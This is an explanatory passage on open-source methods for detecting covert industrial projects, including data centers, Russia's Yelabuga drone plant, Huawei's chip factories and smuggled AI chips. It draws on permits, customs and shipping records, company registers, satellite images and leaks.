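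The French tax authorities have made this kind of comparison on a much larger scale. Property owners must declare a swimming pool because it raises their property tax. In 2021 the authorities began testing software from Google and Capgemini, a French technology company, in nine départements. The software marked pools on public aerial photographs and compared them with the tax records. An official checked each mismatch before the owner had to pay.

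By August 2022 the test had found 20,356 undeclared pools, worth about 10 million euros in extra tax, and the government decided to extend it. An early version of the software reportedly had an error rate of 30 percent and often mistook solar panels for pools.

The software worked despite these errors because France had a list of declared pools in its tax records. The country has around three million pools, and the software could use the list to set aside nearly all of them. Covert data centers would also be rare among legitimate ones, but investigators have no such list. They can exclude data centers with permits from those that appear in images, but a missing permit may mean only that the local government does not publish its permits online.

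In China, comparing official records with satellite images exposed coal plant construction that the central government had ordered to stop. The government gave provinces the power to approve coal plants in late 2014, and they approved far more than the country needed. In 2016 and 2017 it ordered many of these projects to halt or wait. CoalSwarm, a research group now called Global Energy Monitor, checked its list of the plants and their official status against Planet's satellite images. In 2018 it reported that work had started or resumed on 46.7 gigawatts of coal power. A second report that September put all the capacity under development at 259 gigawatts, about as much as the American coal fleet.

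The images became news because the plants were officially listed as "suspended". Without that list, they would have shown only that China was building coal plants, which everyone knew. The provinces had approved the plants, so the case is better evidence that the central government failed to control its provinces than that the construction was secret.

China has since relaxed the restrictions. It approved more than 100 gigawatts of new coal power in each of 2022 and 2023, and builders started work on about 94 gigawatts in 2024, the most since 2015. A picture of a half-built coal plant in China today is therefore unlikely to show that anyone is disobeying an order.

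### Europe, China and the Gulf

European countries publish many of these records. In Ireland, UnGovr draws on local planning registers, the files of the national planning body, emissions licenses and publications from the grid operator. EU law requires an industrial emissions permit for a site that can burn fuel at a rate of 50 megawatts or more. Diesel generators turn about 40 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, so the rule covers sites with roughly 20 megawatts or more of backup power. The EU also requires data centers above 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use every year, but it publishes only combined figures, which don't help locate a particular site.

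Many industrial projects in China need a public environmental report, and local planning offices post investment approvals. In 2025 Bloomberg used such approvals, along with tenders and company filings, to identify plans for about three dozen data centers in the country's western deserts. The plans called for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips of types that American export rules barred from China, but they did not show that the chips had arrived. Military projects are exempt from most of this disclosure, and analysts found the missile silo fields in satellite images.

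The Gulf states generally publish the least. State-owned companies build many of the largest projects, and there is rarely a public hearing or a searchable permit file. Investigators depend on the builders' announcements, documents for lenders and investors, and satellite images. At Ajman, these sources were enough to catch Khazna's early claim about its steel structures, but only after it had announced the project.

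### Shorter warnings in the United States

US air permit records may soon reveal new projects later than they do now. In May, the EPA (2026) proposed letting developers install certain cement pads, wiring and piping before they have an air permit. If the change is adopted, the public could no longer count on hearing about a project before that work starts. The public comment period closed on June 29.

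A second proposal could matter more to people searching for data centers. Federal rules now require a 30-day comment period for major and minor sources, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Minor NSR Public Participation Requirements* (2026). On July 1 the EPA (2026) proposed to drop the federal minimum for minor sources and let state and local agencies decide. The change could cover the diesel generators at data centers, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Under Trump plan, states could slash public participation for many air permits* (2026). Residents might then learn of a project only after its approval, a concern also raised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Moves to Curb Public Input on State Data Center Air Permits*.

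Neither proposal appeared to be final by early December 2026. States could keep their own notice rules, and the permits would still exist. The proposals would harm neighbors who depend on published notices much more than a national count like Business Insider's, which would be little affected because it relies on records requests after the fact.

Federal environmental reviews are also getting shorter. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) counts 195 new "categorical exclusions", which exempt whole types of project from a detailed review, and Power Magazine reports that several agencies have cut their requirements for public comment. These changes affect fewer data centers than the air rules do, because a privately funded project on private land often needs no federal review. They matter most for projects on federal land, where there may be no county zoning case through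 which the public could also learn about the project.

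## Customs, shipping and supply records

A country that publishes no permits still has to buy machines and parts, and some of its suppliers are in countries that keep better records. Trade records can show who equips a plant and sometimes how fast it is producing. They are much less useful for finding a plant that nobody suspects, because most of what a factory buys is ordinary.

### What the records contain

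A bill of lading is the document a shipping company issues for a cargo. It lists the sender, the receiver (the consignee) and usually a "notify party", whom the company contacts when the ship arrives. It also gives the ship, the ports, the container numbers, the weight and a short description of the goods. The importer files a separate customs declaration, which adds the value, the country of origin and a goods code.

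The World Customs Organization sets the first six digits of the product codes in customs records, and nearly all countries use them. Chapter 84 covers mostly machinery, heading 8407 covers spark-ignition piston engines, and 840710 covers those made for aircraft. Each country then adds its own digits, so two countries may use different ten-digit codes for the same engine.

These extra digits can mislead investigators. In September 2024 China banned exports of certain drone engines, listing codes 8407101010 and 8407102010. Frontelligence's *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing* reports that a Russian company had imported L550 drone engines from China under 8407100003, and treats this as a gap in the Chinese list. But if that code came from a Russian customs record, Russia assigned the last four digits, and they don't show how the exporter described the engine in China.

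Access to the data differs a good deal between countries.

| Source | What outsiders can get | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| UN Comtrade | Totals by country and goods code | No company names |
| European Union | Totals by eight-digit code | No company names |
| China | Monthly totals by code and partner | No company names |
| United States | Individual sea shipments, with names | No value or goods code, and importers can hide their names |
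| India | Totals by code | Since 2022, publishing individual records without permission has been an offense |
| Russia | Limited totals, after a halt in 2022 | Individual shipments only through data sellers and leaks |

The federal regulation *Inward foreign manifest* (eCFR) requires every ship that has to report to customs on arriving in the United States to carry a manifest declaring its cargo. Customs sells data from these manifests to the public every day, at the cost of producing it. Companies such as Panjiva, Datamyne and Import Genius use this information in the trade data they offer, according to International Trade Today's *Manifest confidentiality*.

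eCFR's *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports* lists the 22 fields that buyers receive. An importer can have its own name and address removed, and those of its foreign suppliers too. It only has to send in a certification, which lasts two years and can be renewed, and does not have to show that disclosure would harm it. The weight, ship, container number and description of the goods stay public. An analyst might therefore see that a 200-ton transformer had landed in Houston without learning who bought it.

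Most companies that request manifest confidentiality probably have nothing to do with covert construction. Communications Daily's *Manifest Confidentiality* explains that confidentiality stops competitors from identifying an importer's suppliers, but that civil society groups use manifest data to find forced labor in supply chains.

A bigger gap for anyone interested in computers is that a search of American sea manifests would miss many AI servers, which are valuable enough to fly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Advance electronic information for air, truck, and rail cargo* (2012) normally exempts advance data on those shipments from disclosure.

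### Comparing both sides of a trade

Mirror statistics set one country's reported exports against its partner's reported imports of the same goods. Exporters usually report the value at the port of departure, while importers add freight and insurance, so an analyst has to allow for that difference:

gap = reported exports × (1 + freight and insurance) − reported imports

Suppose country A reports exporting $200 million of machine tools to country B last year, and B reports importing $150 million of them from A. If freight and insurance add 6 percent, B should have reported $212 million, which is $62 million more than it did. Some of the machines may have gone on to a third country that A would not have supplied directly.

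The gap has many possible innocent explanations. Machines that left A in December may have reached B in January. B's statistics may exclude goods in its free-trade zones, or its customs officers may have classified some of the machines under another code. One country may suppress figures that would identify a single company, or the two may convert currencies at different rates. The gap also depends on the freight allowance, and using 10 percent instead of 6 would raise the gap to $70 million.

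If late arrivals account for $20 million of a $62 million gap and free-trade zones for $15 million, $27 million remains unexplained. The analyst can then add up several years, which removes most of the effect of late arrivals, or compare weights instead of values. A gap that persists and began soon after new sanctions justifies a closer look at individual shipments. But even a large gap doesn't show where the missing machines are, and they could be in one secret factory or in 300 ordinary workshops.

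### Following ships

International rules require ships of 300 gross tons or more on international voyages to carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity, position, course and speed. Receivers on shore and on satellites pick up the signals, and several companies sell the tracks. The crew also enters the ship's draft, the depth of its hull below the waterline. A ship that enters port with a draft of 9 meters and leaves with 12 has probably taken on cargo.

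A crew can switch off its ship's transponder or broadcast a false position. Satellite radar images can reveal both, because steel ships reflect radar strongly and appear as bright spots on dark water. An analyst uses the transponder signals to calculate where each ship should have been when the satellite passed, then matches those positions to the spots. Any spot left unmatched is an untracked vessel, and a reported position may be false if the image shows no ship there.

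In January 2024 Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues published a global map made this way in *Nature*, using images from 2017 to 2021. They estimated that public tracking data missed 72 to 76 percent of industrial fishing vessels and 21 to 30 percent of transport and energy vessels, which matter more to someone following equipment. Seguin and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that about two-thirds of the industrial fishing vessels they detected in protected coastal waters were untracked. That study covered a smaller area, so the two fishing figures can't be compared to judge whether tracking has improved.

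Ships can go untracked without trying to hide, since some are exempt from tracking requirements and receivers lose signals in crowded waters. Tracks are most useful for ships with a single cargo, such as oil or ore. A big container ship carries thousands of boxes for different customers, so investigators need the bills of lading as well as the track to learn about any one box.

### Russia's drone plant at Yelabuga

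The best-documented recent covert factory is in the Alabuga special economic zone, near Yelabuga in Tatarstan, more than 1,000 kilometers from Ukraine. It makes the Geran-2, a Russian version of Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone. The Washington Post reported the deal between Russia and Iran in November 2022. Ship tracking would not have detected the first deliveries from Iran, which arrived by air.

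In *Is Iran Contributing to Russian Drone Manufacturing in Yelabuga* (2023), Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington cited a report that an Iranian delegation had visited an "empty site" in Yelabuga in January 2023. They tried to identify the site from open sources.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington research group, studied years of satellite images for *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*. It found that builders had started on two large halls as early as March 2021, for some earlier project, and had largely finished the outsides by April 2022. In August 2022 crews began paving around the halls and trucks brought in equipment. Because the buildings were older than the deal, a search for land cleared after the deal would have missed the factory.

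A leak made the purpose clear. In August 2023 the Post published an investigation, reprinted in the Press Herald, based on documents from someone who worked on the project and opposed the war. The documents included factory blueprints, personnel records and a list of parts. The engineers called the drones "boats" and the explosives "bumpers", and referred to Iran as "Ireland" or "Belarus".

The plan was to build 6,000 drones by September 2025, in three stages. Workers would first reassemble drones that Iran had shipped in pieces, then make the bodies themselves and add Iranian engines and electronics, and finally build more than 4,000 drones with little Iranian help. Only 4 of the 130 electronic components came from Russia, and more than 90 percent of the chips and electrical parts came from the West. Researchers at the Institute concluded from the documents that the plant was at least a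 month behind schedule, had probably made bodies for no more than 300 drones, and was unlikely to meet its target.

A second leak supported the first. A group called Prana published documents describing a purchase of technology and parts for 6,000 "Dolphin 632 boats", with output rising to as many as 10,000 a year. Defense One (2024) pointed out that the parts included avionics and an anti-jamming system. C4ADS's *Airborne Axis* used leaked Iranian records to trace the payments. The Russian side paid the Iranian company Sahara Thunder by bank transfer through the United Arab Emirates and in shipments of gold, which would not appear in bank records.

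#### Suppliers

Trade records then showed how the plant replaced Iranian parts with Chinese ones. The Insider's *A shot from Captain Morgan* found customs records of more than 300 kilograms of satellite navigation antennas, worth over $1 million, that a Chinese manufacturer sent to a company called Morgan in August and September 2024. Morgan was based in Yelabuga, which is not known for making consumer electronics that use satellite navigation. It had one official employee, and its founders were 19 or 20 years old. One of them told The Insider by phone that they had set up the company because their supervisors in the zone told them to.

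Paperwork falsely described five tons of metal engine blanks as snowmobile parts. Other records were more open. Frontelligence found customs records that labeled batteries for Morgan as intended for the "special military operation", Russia's term for the war. A second intermediary, Drake, imported parts for 50-horsepower two-stroke engines, which match the Shahed's engine.

Frontelligence also tried to estimate output from one shipment. In August 2024, Drake received 1,050 kilograms of carburetors worth $85,452. Frontelligence calculated that, at a little under a kilogram each, they could equip as many as 1,000 engines. But if a carburetor weighed half a kilogram, there would be about 2,100 carburetors, and if each engine needed two, they would equip half as many engines. Packaging and spares would lower the number of engines further.

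Investigators can also make mistakes with the records. Frontelligence lists what seems to be the same purchase of 7,800 batteries at $91,171 (about $12 per battery) in one place and $980,270 (about $126 per battery) in another. Estimating Morgan's spending would require the original record.

Customs records do not prove that a supplier knew who the customer was. For *Gone fishing* (2026), a joint investigation with The Insider, Nordsint posed as a Russian buyer and told Chinese manufacturers that the parts were for military use. It found a network of companies willing to sell anyway. The Insider checked customs data on the companies' transactions.

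#### Growth and output

Satellite images recorded the plant's growth better than any other source. By early 2026, according to CSIS, the two halls had become a complex of up to 116 buildings, with finished housing for about 20,000 workers. The images also helped show which new buildings belonged to the drone factory. In February 2025, builders extended the factory's security wall around two neighboring halls, and covered walkways connected other halls to the factory. By September 2025, the site had an earth-covered storage building of the kind used for explosives.

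CSIS cautions that images alone can't confirm how many drones the plant makes. Other evidence gives the following estimates.

| Period | Estimated output | Origin of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| To mid-2023 | Bodies for probably no more than 300 drones | The Institute, from leaked documents |
| To April 2024 | About 4,500 drones in total | The Institute |
| 2023 | 2,738 drones | Ukrainian intelligence |
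| January to September 2024 | 5,760 drones | Ukrainian intelligence |
| Early 2026 | More than 5,500 a month | Reports cited by CSIS |
| August 2026 | About 3,000 jet-powered drones a month, plus older models | Ukrainian intelligence |

Iran Watch's *Alabuga Drone Plant* gives the April 2024 figure and reports that the plant was making almost 20 drones per working day, twice the rate in its contract. Novyny.LIVE's *Russia has significantly increased drone production* gives the two Ukrainian figures for 2023 and 2024. If output was steady through 2024, those two figures imply about 5,300 drones by the end of April, reasonably close to the Institute's 4,500. The plant met its target of 6,000 almost a year early, so the doubts in 2023 were wrong.

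The agreement between the two estimates is less reassuring than it looks. The Institute bases its analyses partly on the number of drones launched at Ukraine, as Albright and Faragasso (2024), in *Imagery Update*, explain, and launch counts generally come from the Ukrainian military. The reasoning is simple:

production = launches + growth in the stockpile − imports

This gives the combined output of all Russian factories, and it depends on what counts as a drone. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counted 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the rest decoys. The total is close to the 5,500 a month that CSIS cites, but the strike drones alone are far fewer.

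Russia was openly publicizing the factory by July 2025. State television showed drones on the assembly line and called it the biggest drone factory in the world (RNZ, 2025). Construction has continued. Radio Liberty compared images from May 2025 and May 2026 and found that the zone had grown by 340 hectares (Ukrinform, *Alabuga Special Economic Zone, where Russia manufactures Shaheds, expands by 340 hectares*). In September 2026, *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (Zoria, 2026) described further production halls. That month, *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga* (The New Voice of Ukraine) reported about 42,000 square meters of underground workshops, which analysts could measure because they had images from the construction.

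The Insider's *Number of air defense positions around Russia’s Alabuga drone production hub rises* (2026) reports 33 air defense positions around the zone by October 21, the same total as the 31 towers and two missile sites known around Vladimir Putin's residence at Valdai. The plant kept growing despite publicity, which did lead to sanctions on some of its suppliers.

Russia's newest drones may be easier to count by their engines. *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* (Aris, 2026) reports, citing Ukrainian intelligence, that Russia depends entirely on Chinese turbojets for these drones, at $35,000 to $40,000 each. With one engine per drone, 3,000 drones a month need engines worth $105 million to $120 million. Someone with complete sales records from the engine makers could work out an upper limit on production without seeing the factory.

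### Counting from the supply side

In supply-side accounting, investigators take the total production of a good and subtract what they can trace to known owners. The remainder is the most that anyone could be hiding. The method works best for goods with few makers, because a reliable production total is easier to establish.

AI chips suit this method unusually well. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A factory for such chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today.

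The paper's July 2026 calculation used Epoch AI's figures, which identify the owners of 15.7 million of 20.2 million units. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. The paper calls these units chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3 percent of the world's stock, which implies a similar total of about 22 million.

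By the paper's estimate, about a million chips will stay untraced. Running them all in one place would take about a gigawatt of power, so they are more likely to be scattered. Tracing a chip to a buyer also does not establish where it is now, because it may have moved since the sale.

#### Chips smuggled to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates in two ways how many chips reached China in violation of American export rules.

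The first estimate starts with chips that left legal supply chains. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing, and two cases account for nearly 90 percent of them. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. This gap is like those in mirror statistics and has the same weakness. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

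It then adjusts for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China / share of smuggling detected

The last term, the detection rate, is close to a guess. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 percent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent, while a note gives 10 to 60 percent. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, a detection rate of 25 percent would imply a total of 600,000. A rate of 10 percent would imply 1.5 million, and a rate of 80 percent would imply fewer than 190,000.

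The second estimate starts with dealers inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Reporters from The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times had each found roughly 70 to 100 dealers. Epoch AI multiplies a range of 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 by yearly sales of about 200 to 12,000 chips per dealer, then adds a share for chips that bypass the dealers. For 2025 it widens the range of dealers because fewer reports counted them.

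| Estimate through 2025 | Median, H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, April 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

Smuggled compute would make up about a third of China's AI computing capacity at the median estimate and more than half at the upper end.

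Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, which narrows the interval. Some cases appear in both sets of evidence, so this is less safe than it would be if they were fully separate. The agreement with ChinaTalk is also weak confirmation, since both organizations draw on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security. I trust the conclusion that smuggling reached hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents much more than I trust the median estimate.

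Even with so few makers, an outsider can miss enough chips for several of the biggest data centers. The makers and their governments could miss fewer by recording serial numbers and checking where the chips are.

### Motors and machine tools

Thousands of companies make electric motors, and many countries make machine tools. Nobody has a complete list of what they produced, and used machines change hands for decades. Without a reliable total, investigators can't calculate how many machines are unaccounted for by subtracting those with known owners.

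Comparing totals is no better at finding a single plant. Suppose a country imports 100 million small motors a year and a covert factory needs 50,000 of them. If the import statistics are off by 1 percent, the error is a million motors, 20 times what the factory uses. The factory could also buy from domestic wholesalers, and then its purchases would not appear in customs records under its name.

Investigators can sometimes count a scarcer part instead. Many advanced machine tools use electronic controllers from a few companies, such as Fanuc in Japan and Siemens in Germany, and China makes most of the world's strong rare-earth magnets, which go into the best compact motors. Records from those suppliers would cover much of the market for high-end machines. Investigators would learn little from them about cheap motors or older tools, which may be good enough for the job.

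The carburetors at Yelabuga came from a company that makes them for motorcycles, and the Institute found that none of the electronic parts in the leaked list appeared to be exclusively for military drones. The records were informative because investigators already knew about the plant and could search for companies near it. An order of motorcycle carburetors for an unknown company in another town would probably have gone unnoticed.

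## Tenders, company registers, job adverts and people who talk

Customs records led investigators to Morgan, the front company near the Yelabuga drone plant, but they had to phone one of its founders to learn who had ordered it to be set up. To find out who owns a site or what it is for, investigators also look up the companies involved, read what contractors and recruiters publish, and talk to people who have worked on the project or sold it equipment.

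### Following a shell company

A company register usually gives a company's founding date, its official address and the name of someone who can sign for it. Britain's register, which is free to search, also lists directors, major owners and loans secured on the company's property. Chinese registers list shareholders, and commercial services such as Tianyancha make them easy to search. Most American states do not publish owners' names. But a company formed in one state generally has to register in any other state where it does business, and the second filing may name a manager the first left out.

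An investigator who starts with an unfamiliar name on a deed would typically:

1. copy every name, address, phone number and date from the company's filings;
2. search for other companies with the same details;
3. follow the shareholders upward to a person, a listed company or a government body;
4. look for lenders in county land records, which include mortgages, and in the public notices that American lenders generally file when they accept equipment as security;
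5. search from the other end, in the lists of subsidiaries that big listed companies publish and in the prospectuses of companies about to sell shares.

Lenders can ask a company questions that its neighbors can't, so a bank that lends a billion dollars to an empty shell company has almost certainly seen a lease or a guarantee from a richer one. A company's prospectus usually has to describe its main customers. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, has described ties between Huawei and chip suppliers such as MaxOne that came to light as the suppliers went public.

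Most links between companies also have an innocent explanation.

| Link between two companies | Possible meaning | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same address | One organization runs both | Both use the office of a firm that registers companies |
| Same director | Common owner | A professional director with hundreds of such posts |
| Same lender | Parts of one project | The bank lends to the whole industry |
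| Transferred patents | Shared research | An ordinary sale |
| Staff who moved together | One team under two names | A layoff or a better offer |

Two companies that share a workshop in an industrial park are probably connected. A shared legal address is weaker evidence, since a single building in Wilmington, Delaware, is the legal address of more than 250,000 companies.

### Tenders, contractors and job adverts

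A tender is an invitation to bid for a contract. Public bodies and state-owned companies often have to publish theirs, while private companies mostly don't. A tender for equipment normally gives the quantity, specifications, place and delivery date, and a later notice may name the winner. If a state-owned company asks for twelve chillers of 2 megawatts each, that is enough cooling for about 20 megawatts of IT power. But the buyer may cancel the order, or may have bought other chillers under a separate notice.

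Contractors often publicize their work to win more. In October 2023 Bloomberg reported that Taiwanese companies were helping to build chip plants linked to Huawei in southern China. According to OODA Loop, a security news site that summarized the investigation, a supplier called Cica-Huntek had announced on its website that it would build chemical supply systems for two of the chipmakers. The company removed the notice after Bloomberg asked about it, so an investigator should save a copy of such a page before calling the company. Reporters identified other contractors by the names and logos on the safety vests of workers buying food from street vendors outside a site in Shenzhen.

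Job adverts give a place and a list of skills, and sometimes a start date. If a company with no known factory wants technicians to maintain a particular chipmaking machine, it probably has that machine or expects to get it. The number of adverts is a poor guide to the number of jobs, because recruiters repost old adverts and collect applications for posts that don't exist yet. Employees' own profiles can supply some of the missing information. Bloomberg's *China Secretly Transforms Huawei Into Most Powerful Chip War Weapon* (2023) found five former employees of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, who wrote on LinkedIn that they had joined Huawei in 2021 or 2022.

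### Asking the suppliers

Some equipment is so specialized that only a few companies make it. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. Large transformers have more makers, but each unit is custom-ordered for a particular grid connection. Chipmaking tools have the most concentrated production. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports that only Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan could make one kind of etching machine that advanced memory chips require. The maker usually sends engineers to install and service such a machine, so it may know the site even when an intermediary placed the order. It is much less likely to know where a secondhand machine went.

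Analysts question executives at listed suppliers every quarter, and the executives often say enough to identify a customer without naming it. When Lam's finance chief told them that perhaps the company's largest customer, a Chinese maker of flash memory, had been strong in 2022 and "went away in '23" after new export rules, anyone who followed the industry could probably guess the name.

An analyst can add up this kind of information to estimate what a secretive buyer spends. In October 2024, Patel and his co-authors at SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's network of chip factories would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools that year, 27 percent more than in 2023. That implies about $13 billion over the two years. SemiAnalysis later wrote that Huawei had bought "over $9B" of tools. The figures may cover different companies or periods, but the gap suggests that such estimates could easily be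 off by several billion dollars.

Trade reporters rely more on engineers and salespeople, who may hear of a project before construction starts. In November 2020 the Los Angeles Times (2020) reported, citing chip industry engineers and executives, that Huawei was planning a chip plant. The plant would start with chips of a type that was 15 years old and reach the more advanced 28-nanometer type by the end of 2021. (A smaller number of nanometers generally means a more advanced chip.) People in the trade are often right about what a company intends, but the company can easily miss its planned dates.

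A July 2026 story shows how reporters check a rumor. The Information, a technology news site, reported that an unidentified state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion lithography machines, which print fine circuits on silicon, and planned to make about five that year and roughly 20 in 2027. ASML's shares fell 8 percent. The next day Reuters, citing one person, named the company as Aishengna. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* added details from records. Aishengna dated from August 2023, had registered capital of 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) and belonged to two state-owned shareholders. It had no website. Corporate and recruitment records gave it the same Shanghai address as Yuliangsheng, a startup that had begun testing a prototype of such a machine the year before.

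The shared address makes the source's account much more believable, since the source had said that Aishengna absorbed Yuliangsheng's team. It does not confirm that the company has made any machines. A reporter would need a customer, a photograph or someone from the factory floor to confirm that.

### Huawei's chip factories

In May 2019 the United States restricted sales to Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. Huawei then needed its own supply of chips, but the restrictions would have applied to any factory it openly owned. It therefore kept quiet about its connection to the factories, which stood in and around large cities where anyone could see them.

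The story became widely known in August 2023, when Reuters' *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (2023) relayed a Bloomberg report on a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group. The association believed that Huawei had bought two plants, was building three more and was receiving about $30 billion from the state. Its members had good contacts among toolmakers, but they also had a commercial interest in how a Chinese rival was treated.

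Bloomberg's report on the Taiwanese contractors followed in October. Within days Taiwan's economy minister promised an investigation, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan to probe suppliers helping Huawei build chip plants under the radar*. She told lawmakers that the four companies were working on waste water and environmental systems, which Taiwan did not restrict. Her description of their work gave the report some official support.

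In December 2023 Bloomberg used Tianyancha to trace a Shenzhen city investment fund's money to about a dozen companies in the chip supply chain, including three chip plants with links to Huawei. TrendForce (2023), a Taiwanese research firm, called the fund a swift response to the American restrictions. One of the companies was SiCarrier, a toolmaker founded in 2021 that was the largest shareholder in a maker of optical equipment. China's patent office had published the transfer of about a dozen patents from Huawei to SiCarrier. Reporters visited a SiCarrier workshop on the top floor of a six-story building, where an evacuation map showed what each area made.

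The register showed that the city owned shares in these companies. Bloomberg's evidence that Huawei directed the work came mostly from anonymous sources. One said that recruits at SiCarrier were told not to reveal whom they really worked for. Huawei denied receiving government help to develop chip technology and called the report "speculation and conjecture based on information online".

In October 2024, Patel and colleagues combined an ownership chart with satellite images. They found that Pengjin, a company free to import most Western tools, was building across the street from PXW, which the United States had blacklisted. At SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, an enclosed overhead track carried silicon wafers between a blacklisted building and one that could still import tools. Unlike a company register, the images could show that legally separate factories were close enough to share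 machines, but not whether they did.

That December, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) restricted sales to ten companies, including SiCarrier, Yuliangsheng and the memory maker SwaySure, because of their links to Huawei's chip effort. The legal test was a "significant risk" that they would contribute to that effort, a much weaker standard than proof that Huawei owned or ran them. Aishengna already existed but was not among the ten.

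In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei was behind three plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. According to heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, the evidence came from people close to the manufacturers, visits to the area and Planet satellite images from 2022 and 2025. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) says that Huawei ran one plant, to make 7-nanometer phone and AI chips, while SiCarrier and SwaySure ran the others. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* adds that all three had the same distinctive style, which hinted that one organization had commissioned them.

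But people in the industry disagreed about which company ran which plant. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, cite sources who thought the plant described as Huawei's own was more likely SwaySure's. They also report, from Korean media, that Huawei controlled at least 11 plants through seven companies. The total is uncertain, because their breakdown gives nine plants to three of the companies and a Korean outlet's satellite analysis gives another three to SwaySure, which already makes 12. Part of the evidence for Huawei's control was talk among factory employees.

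Satellites could date the construction at Guanlan to 2022 and measure the buildings. Air-handling equipment and chemical tanks would have helped an analyst recognize them as chip plants. But images could not show that Huawei was behind them or what type of chip they were built to make. Better images would not have settled whether one building belonged to Huawei or SwaySure.

Some of the secrecy has since gone. SiCarrier showed about 30 of its tools at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, and in September Huawei published a three-year plan for its AI chips. By May 2026, state television was showing a vice-premier's visit to Huawei's secretive chip laboratory in Shanghai, the South China Morning Post reported. In July 2026, *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) described another memory plant that Huawei was reportedly building in Shenzhen with SwaySure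 and the government. DIGITIMES's *華為傳進軍DRAM製造 深圳蓋12吋晶圓廠挑戰記憶體三雄* (2026) gives the plant's target output as 140,000 wafers a month. An analyst could now compare that figure with the size of whatever is built.

### The lithography machine in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light machine inside a guarded Shenzhen laboratory, where no satellite could have seen it. Chipmakers use EUV light to print the finest circuits. Until then only ASML had mastered the technology, and it had never sold an EUV machine to China. The team completed the prototype in early 2025, and by December it was generating EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

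Two people with knowledge of the project gave the main account, and others supported parts of it. They described elaborate security. One recruit received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus, then recognized former colleagues inside who were also using aliases. Another person independently confirmed that false cards were used. Huawei, which coordinated a network of companies and institutes with thousands of engineers, kept its teams apart so that few people knew the whole plan. Some employees slept at work during the week, and those on sensitive tasks had limited access to their phones.

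Reuters also found traces in public sources. A team under Lin Nan, once ASML's head of light source technology, had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. An optics institute in Changchun had advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers in March. Government documents offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) to chip experts working abroad. Older ASML equipment was still selling on Alibaba's auction site in October 2025.

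A careful reader could have collected all of this evidence without learning that the machine existed. The patents and adverts showed that Chinese institutes were working on EUV light, which was not in dispute. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive still thought that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. The prototype was already complete by then, but it has made no chips, so it does not prove him wrong.

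Satellite images could have shown the laboratory building, its fences and any new cooling equipment. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor, but Shenzhen has thousands of those. An ASML machine draws roughly a megawatt, and a crude copy might need several times as much, but that much power use would not stand out in an industrial district, nor would the heat in thermal images.

The account depends on a few anonymous people. Its best-supported parts are the machine's existence and the false identities, while the 2030 date is an opinion. Reuters had no photograph of the machine, and the Chinese authorities did not respond. In her July 2026 report on the simpler machines, Potkin wrote that the EUV system was still years from production.

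### Estimating the chance of a leak

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would have needed too many silent people. Write N for the number of people who know, p for the chance that any one of them exposes the secret in a given year, and t for the number of years. Then:

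- yearly leak rate f = 1 − (1 − p)^N
- chance of exposure L = 1 − e^(−t × f)

Grimes estimated p from three scandals by assuming that each had a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it came out. Solving the formulas for p gives:

p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N)

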